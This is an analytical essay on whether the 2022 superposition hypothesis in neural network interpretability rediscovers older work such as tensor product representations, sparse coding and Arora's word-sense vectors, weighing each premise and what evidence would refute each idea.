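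The fits clearly beat the baseline in nearly every case, including on the full-stop vectors of all seven language models. The exceptions were the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. As a control, McCoy and colleagues ran the same test on artificial models whose codes they knew. The fit predicted missing pairs when the model combined fillers and roles systematically, and failed when each pair had an independent code. The fits' success is therefore unlikely to result only from the flexibility of a linear map, although an extra penalty on the fit's weights helped it to generalise.

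Zhang and McCoy ran a smaller version of this test. On lists with pairs missing from the fit, substitution still gave the right output 94% of the time on average across six networks, with a range of 82% to 100%. For sentence vectors, they measured only the variance explained, which fell from 97% to 95%. This is weaker evidence, because the vectors for "artist" as subject and as object probably have much in common, and a code that adds word and role vectors without binding them would also capture that shared part.

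Even the successful predictions don't single out tensor products in the narrow sense. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of their formula, so the fit can't show which of them a network uses. They say they care about the structure these schemes share, which is binding by multiplication and combining by addition. They don't claim that the networks compute outer products, and they leave open how the vectors arise.

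The missing pairs were left out only of the fit. The network had seen them in training, so the test doesn't show that it can handle combinations it has never seen. Networks are often bad at this. Kim and Linzen showed in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues make an analogy with word embeddings. If the training text never contained "queen", the vectors for "king", "man" and "woman" could be just as orderly, but the vector for "queen" would keep its random initial values.

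## Whether superposition is a rediscovery: the argument premise by premise

The case for calling the superposition hypothesis a rediscovery goes like this:

1. Long before 2022, researchers stored more items than a layer has dimensions by giving the items nearly orthogonal vectors.
2. They worked out how much the items interfere and why only a few can be active at once.
3. They called this superposition.
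4. The 2022 hypothesis therefore adds only a new setting, the trained network.

The premises about storage and interference are largely true. The premise about the name is true of a different idea, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The best evidence for a rediscovery comes from a 2016 study of word vectors, not from the work of the 1980s and 1990s.

### More items than dimensions, few at a time

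Some older schemes clearly fit the 2022 definition of superposition. Smolensky's Theorem 3.5 covers strings of any length whose positions have random role vectors, so there can be more roles than role units. Plate proposed giving each feature a random vector and adding the vectors, and noted that the number of features would then be only loosely related to the number of dimensions.

The letter-triple memory that Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed in 1988 is a borderline case. It had 2,000 units for 15,625 possible triples. Each triple's pattern contained about 28 units, and two triples shared 0.4 units on average, so the cosine between their patterns was about 0.014. But a unit shared by two stored triples was simply on, so activations didn't add and the representation wasn't linear.

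Two of the best-known older ideas don't support the claim about storage. Coarse coding deliberately gives neighbouring positions almost identical patterns. Olshausen and Field's first dictionaries had no more elements than an image patch has pixels. Their later dictionaries have more, but each element has its own neuron, so the neurons' activities are not in superposition.

The claim about interference is even better supported. Smolensky gave the exact size of an intrusion, and Rosenfeld and Touretzky gave formulas for the number of units needed to keep errors rare, as did Plate. These formulas take the items to be stored as given, and the designer then chooses a large enough memory. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues can also leave a feature out, which loses accuracy on that feature but reduces interference with the others. This trade-off explains why a network would come to hold more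 features than it has dimensions, while the older formulas give the number of features a layer can hold.

### The same word for two ideas

Olshausen and Field's "linear superposition" and von der Malsburg's "superposition catastrophe" both use the word in its older sense of adding vectors. The claim that they "called this superposition" is true in that sense, but the argument works only if "this" means representing more features than dimensions.

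A defender of the argument can reply that the name doesn't matter. If Plate's sums of random vectors represent more features than they have dimensions, they are in superposition whatever he called them. This reply is sound, and some recent definitions make it stronger. In their 2026 paper on comparing networks, Liu and colleagues define a representation as being in superposition if it is a linear function of more features than there are neurons. Their definition doesn't require training or nearly orthogonal directions. By that definition, the phenomenon is certainly older than 2022. The superposition *hypothesis* is the separate claim that trained networks contain the phenomenon.

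### What training produces

We can work out from the older theorems how many features a transformer layer has room for, but not whether training will use that room. In the toy experiments, the linear and ReLU networks had the same nearly orthogonal directions available, but only the ReLU network used them to represent extra features.

The superposition hypothesis is an empirical claim about trained networks. One could object that trained networks are just the "new setting" the argument refers to, but the setting is part of what the hypothesis claims. If transformers turned out to have no more features than dimensions, the hypothesis would be false, even though every theorem by Smolensky and Plate would still be true.

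A better objection is that others had already made a similar claim about trained vectors. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied word embeddings, which assign each word one vector regardless of its meaning in a particular sentence. "Tie", for example, can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening. The paper claimed that the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if someone labelled every occurrence by sense and trained a separate vector for each sense.

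For a word with two senses, their Theorem 2 gives the weights:

**v** ≈ *f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₂) · **v**₁ + *f*₂/(*f*₁ + *f*₂) · **v**₂

*f*₁ and *f*₂ are how often the two senses occur in the training text. If three quarters of the uses of "bat" refer to the animal and the rest to the cricket bat, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The proof assumes that every short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector, and that words whose vectors point in a similar direction are more likely to occur there. Then a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of its neighbours. Three quarters of the neighbours of "bat" come from texts about the animal, so their average weights the two senses 0.75 and 0.25, and a linear function preserves those weights.

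Arora and colleagues tested this with artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, say "banana" and "door", and replaced both words in each pair with one new token throughout Wikipedia. They trained a vector for the token and compared it with the weighted sum of the two original vectors. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between the two was 0.91 for GloVe, a common type of embedding. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06.

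Real words don't come with labelled senses, and there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora et al. therefore required different words to share the same components. They used sparse coding, citing Olshausen and Field, to write every word vector as a sum of at most five "atoms of discourse" from a dictionary of about 2,000. The five atoms for "tie" lie close to words about clothing, league seasons, match scores, electrical wires and opera singers. The opera atom is a mistake, and they report that the last one or two atoms are often wrong.

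With 2,000 sparse directions in 300 dimensions, these word vectors fit the 2022 definition of superposition. The choice of 2,000 also had empirical support. When the algorithm was run several times from random starting points, many of the same directions reappeared, so merging the sets from two runs gave a set of about the same size. Checking whether features reappear when training is repeated is one way to distinguish real sparse features from an arbitrary fit, and sparse autoencoders trained on transformers have had trouble with this test.

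Even so, the 2016 result covers only part of the 2022 hypothesis. Each word has just one vector, so the vector for "tie" includes the clothing sense even in a football report. In the toy model, a feature contributes to the activation vector only when it is present in the input. Arora and colleagues also don't show that any later layer of a network reads the atoms separately. The atoms are coarser than word senses, since a dictionary lists far more than 2,000 senses.

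Elhage and colleagues claim the demonstration of superposition as their own, not the idea. They say they know of no earlier unambiguous demonstration that a neural network has features in superposition. In the toy model, the experimenters know the features, so superposition is the "ground truth" and not just a helpful way of describing the network afterwards. The distinction is fair, because a sparse dictionary can also fit data that have no sparse structure. But the experimenters can be certain because they put the sparse features into the data, which nobody can do for the text that a language model learns from.

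### When superposition appears

The designers of the older schemes chose how many vectors to use, so they did not need to explain when a network would use more vectors than dimensions. In the toy model, this depends on how sparse and important the features are, with sudden changes between outcomes.

Compressed sensing has the nearest older counterpart to these sudden changes. As we vary the number of nonzero entries in a list and the number of measurements, we cross a sharp boundary between almost surely recovering the list and almost surely failing to. Elhage and colleagues call the parallel "suspicious" but don't know how to connect the two. The compressed sensing boundary is for recovering the whole list, and it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. In the toy model, the change is in whether the trained network represents a particular feature, and it appears with two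 features in a single dimension. The toy model's features also differ in importance, so the network may give up some to recover others more accurately, whereas compressed sensing normally tries to recover every entry.

The geometric shapes have closer precedents. Mathematicians call three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane the Mercedes-Benz frame. In a comment published with the paper, Fred Zhang connected the measure of a feature's dimensionality with the *leverage score*, an existing measure of how much one row contributes to a matrix. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, so if the vectors are evenly spread, the features' dimensionalities should add up to the number of dimensions, as they do in the regular shapes. Three features in a triangle get 2/3 of a dimension each, for a total of two, and eight features in a square antiprism get 3/8 each, for a total of three.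 The arrangements and the measure are therefore old, but the finding that training produces the arrangements under certain conditions is new.

The account of when superposition appears also predicts that features in real networks will share neurons more often when they are rarer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the proportion of polysemantic neurons increases from earlier to later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. This is only mild support, because they knew about the trend before they built the model, and later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways too.

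They also predict less superposition in *mixture-of-experts* models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. Superposition saves neurons, and in an ordinary network every neuron uses computation on every input. If unneeded neurons used no computation, a network could give each rare feature its own neuron. Nothing in the theory of tensor products or vector symbolic architectures implies this prediction, because it depends on which resources are limited during training.

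### How often features occur together

Elhage and colleagues say their work differs notably from the neuroscience they had read in treating the probability of features occurring together as central. They give two examples. Neurons that represent the spatial frequencies in a small part of the visual field must be able to represent white noise, which contains every frequency at once, so they have little room for superposition. Neurons that represent reaching movements towards separate targets can share their capacity much more, because an arm reaches for only one target at a time.

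The older literature also took sparsity into account. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's capacity formula depends on the number of symbols present at once. Hinton and colleagues suggested choosing the width of the circles in coarse coding according to the distance between dots that appear together. Olshausen and Field's cost function amounts to assuming that each coefficient is usually near zero and occasionally large.

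Giving each feature a probability of being active, instead of fixing the number of active features, changes little by itself. If a million independent features are each active on one input in 50,000, an average of 20 are active per input, and on about 97% of inputs the number is between 11 and 29. A formula for a fixed number between 20 and 30 would therefore be a good approximation.

The probabilities matter more when features are not independent. Two networks can have the same average number of active features even if "red" and "blue" often occur together in one and never in the other. A designer who draws vectors at random gives these two features the same typical overlap in both cases. In the toy networks, the overlap between two features depends on how often they occur together. Hinton and colleagues' advice about the width of the circles comes closest to this, but the width is a single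 number for the whole code.

### Computing with shared neurons

Vector symbolic architectures also "compute in superposition", but only with operations that are linear in each input. The network that maps letters to meanings in the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues is a better candidate for an older version of the 2022 claim. Its middle layer can compute an arbitrary function of the words with very few errors, using half as many units as there are words.

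However, it works for only one word at a time, because an output unit switches on only if every active middle unit supports it. Suppose two words are present, each word activates 100 middle units, each unit serves 200 words, and each element of meaning occurs in 1% of words. A unit that belongs to the second word has an 87% chance of supporting a given element of the first word's meaning. The chance that all 100 do is less than one in a million, so the network would almost always fail to produce the correct meaning.

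The absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues trained has 100 features and 40 neurons. It can receive several features at once, but it rarely did when it was using the most superposition. When each feature was active 1% of the time, two or more were active on about a quarter of inputs. At 0.1%, where all the neurons were highly polysemantic, this happened on only about one input in 200. The experiment is therefore closer to the 1986 calculation than it first appears.

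Two differences remain. The 2022 network learned its solution through training, whereas the 1986 calculation assumed a design with random sets of words. The 1986 network that was trained had 20 middle units for 20 words, so it didn't need superposition. The later theory is also more general. The construction by Hänni and colleagues computes every pairwise combination of many features while several of them are active. Adler and Shavit's limits on such computation have no counterpart in the older counts, which concern storage.

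Elhage and colleagues also conclude that if a network can compute with compressed features, brain areas that receive compressed signals, as Isely and colleagues propose, might not need to decompress them completely. On this view, any neural code could be compressed to some extent. The toy experiment shows that this is possible in principle, but it isn't evidence about brains.

### Whether the directions are the network's own

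In a tensor product representation or a vector symbolic architecture, the vectors for "cat" and "subject" are known to be the real units of the representation, because the designer chose them and the system uses them to unbind. The superposition hypothesis claims that such units exist even in networks whose vectors nobody chose. It also gives researchers the goal of listing all of a network's features. Elhage and colleagues say that a method that can do this "solves" superposition, because one could then make statements about everything the network represents, including things nobody thought to look for.

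Recovering unknown directions from compressed signals is not new in itself. Isely and colleagues did it in 2010 with artificial data, Hillar and Sommer proved when the answer is unique, and Arora and colleagues did it with word vectors.

Liu and colleagues trained two small networks, starting from different random weights, to compress and reconstruct the same features. The networks settled on different directions, but both reconstructed the features almost perfectly as long as they had enough neurons for compressed sensing to work. The real units would therefore be the features, since two networks can share them even when their directions differ. The networks received the true features during training, so the experiment shows that the information survives compression. Recovering it without the true features is harder.

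A transformer trained only to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello seemed at first to be evidence against linear representation. Researchers could tell from its activations which squares were occupied and by which colour, but they needed a probe with a hidden layer because linear probes failed. Olah suggested that the model might have linear features other than the ones the researchers were looking for. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, found that a linear probe did work if it was trained to classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Changing the activations along the probe's directions made the model play moves that were legal on the altered board.

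Elhage and colleagues published Nanda's account alongside their paper, and he considers the episode a case where the linear representation hypothesis could have been wrong but turned out right. The result is good evidence that the model has its own directions and that they differed from the ones researchers expected. It isn't evidence about whether there are more features than dimensions. The episode also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because after any failed probe a defender can say that the researchers looked for the wrong features. Here the defender named a class of alternatives and someone found one, but without that step the reply could protect the hypothesis from any evidence.

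Templeton and colleagues remark that dictionary learning would not have started from the wrong assumption about colours. But they cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello model. They expect that their own largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is orders of magnitude short of all the model's features. They call features and superposition a pragmatically useful theory that "still isn't that tested", and think it quite plausible that some features have several dimensions. The claim about the network's own units goes further beyond the older work than any other candidate for novelty, and it has the least evidence.

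### Who credited whom

Elhage and colleagues already said in the first version of their paper, from September 2022, that superposition wasn't novel, and they linked it to compressed sensing and to distributed codes in neuroscience. Their account of where the idea came from was shorter than in the current version and named "two separate origins". One was the discovery of polysemantic neurons, which had led researchers to suggest superposition as an explanation. The other was work by Cheung and others on storing several complete models in one set of weights, so that learning a new task doesn't erase an old one.

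On the current page, Elhage and colleagues call the work by Arora and colleagues the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of, and say that Gabriel Goh extended the idea from word vectors to other kinds of embedding. They have also added a section on sparse coding and dictionary learning to the first version's review of related work, and they thank two researchers for pointing out work they had missed. The sentence about "ground truth" is also new. It identifies what the toy model contributes beyond fitting a sparse dictionary to trained vectors, which is what Arora and colleagues had done.

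Readers also pointed to vector symbolic architectures and to frame theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the Mercedes-Benz arrangement. Elhage and colleagues added short notes on both and said that many core ideas of vector symbolic architectures are closely related to superposition. They said they didn't understand this work deeply enough to review it in detail.

Olah's 2023 note on distributed representation claimed no novelty. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. They discussed compressed sensing and frames, and wrote that superposition is "arguably just taking these ideas seriously in the context of neural representations". They traced the modern notion of superposition to Arora and colleagues and to Goh, and dictionary learning to Olshausen and Field.

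Calling superposition a "subtype" of distributed representation isn't quite right under the 1986 definition, which requires many units to represent each item. For example, a layer can represent four features with two neurons by assigning two features to each neuron, in opposite directions. This is superposition because there are more features than dimensions, but each feature affects only one neuron. "Subtype" fits better with van Gelder's definition, in which a representation is distributed if the same resources represent several items.

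A rediscovery has to be independent of the original, so it also matters who credited whom. Arora and colleagues took the method of sparse coding from Olshausen and Field, and the researchers who now train sparse autoencoders cite both, so that method wasn't rediscovered. Vector symbolic architectures are a better case, since Elhage and colleagues report that readers told them about the connection after publication. That overlap covers the use of nearly orthogonal vectors to hold many items, but not the claim about training.

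Influence now also runs in the other direction. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biological research institute, use the 2022 vocabulary to compare brains and artificial networks. Smolensky, McCoy and others now test whether ordinary trained networks learn tensor product representations. The claim that they do resembles the superposition hypothesis in that training would arrive, unaided, at a scheme a designer could use.

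### What would refute each idea

A method of representing things can be useless but not false. Smolensky's theorems hold whether or not any brain or network uses tensor products. Evidence can refute only a claim that something in the world uses the method. The table therefore covers distributed representation in the 1986 sense, sparse coding as the theory of the visual cortex that Olshausen and Field proposed, and, for tensor products, the recent hypothesis about trained networks.

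| | Distributed representation | Sparse coding | Tensor product representation | Superposition hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | an item, as a pattern over units that also serve other items | an image, as the activity of a few units | a structure, as a sum of filler-role pairs | the features of an input, as a sum of directions, with more possible features than dimensions |
| Who chooses the vectors | the designer in coarse coding, training in the word network | a learning algorithm, though the researcher sets the size of the dictionary | the designer in Smolensky's method, training in the recent hypothesis | training |
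| What must be sparse | the items present at once | the active units | nothing if the roles are linearly independent, otherwise the filled roles | the active features |
| How binding works | units that respond to combinations, such as a range of heights together with a range of widths | no separate mechanism, so a combination needs its own element | the outer product of filler and role | no mechanism in the hypothesis itself |
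| What would refute it | damage to one unit that erases one item and leaves the rest intact | simple cells that respond strongly to most natural images | fits that can't predict pairs they were not fitted to, or edits to one pair that disturb the others | no more reliably detectable features than dimensions, or errors that don't match the overlaps between directions |
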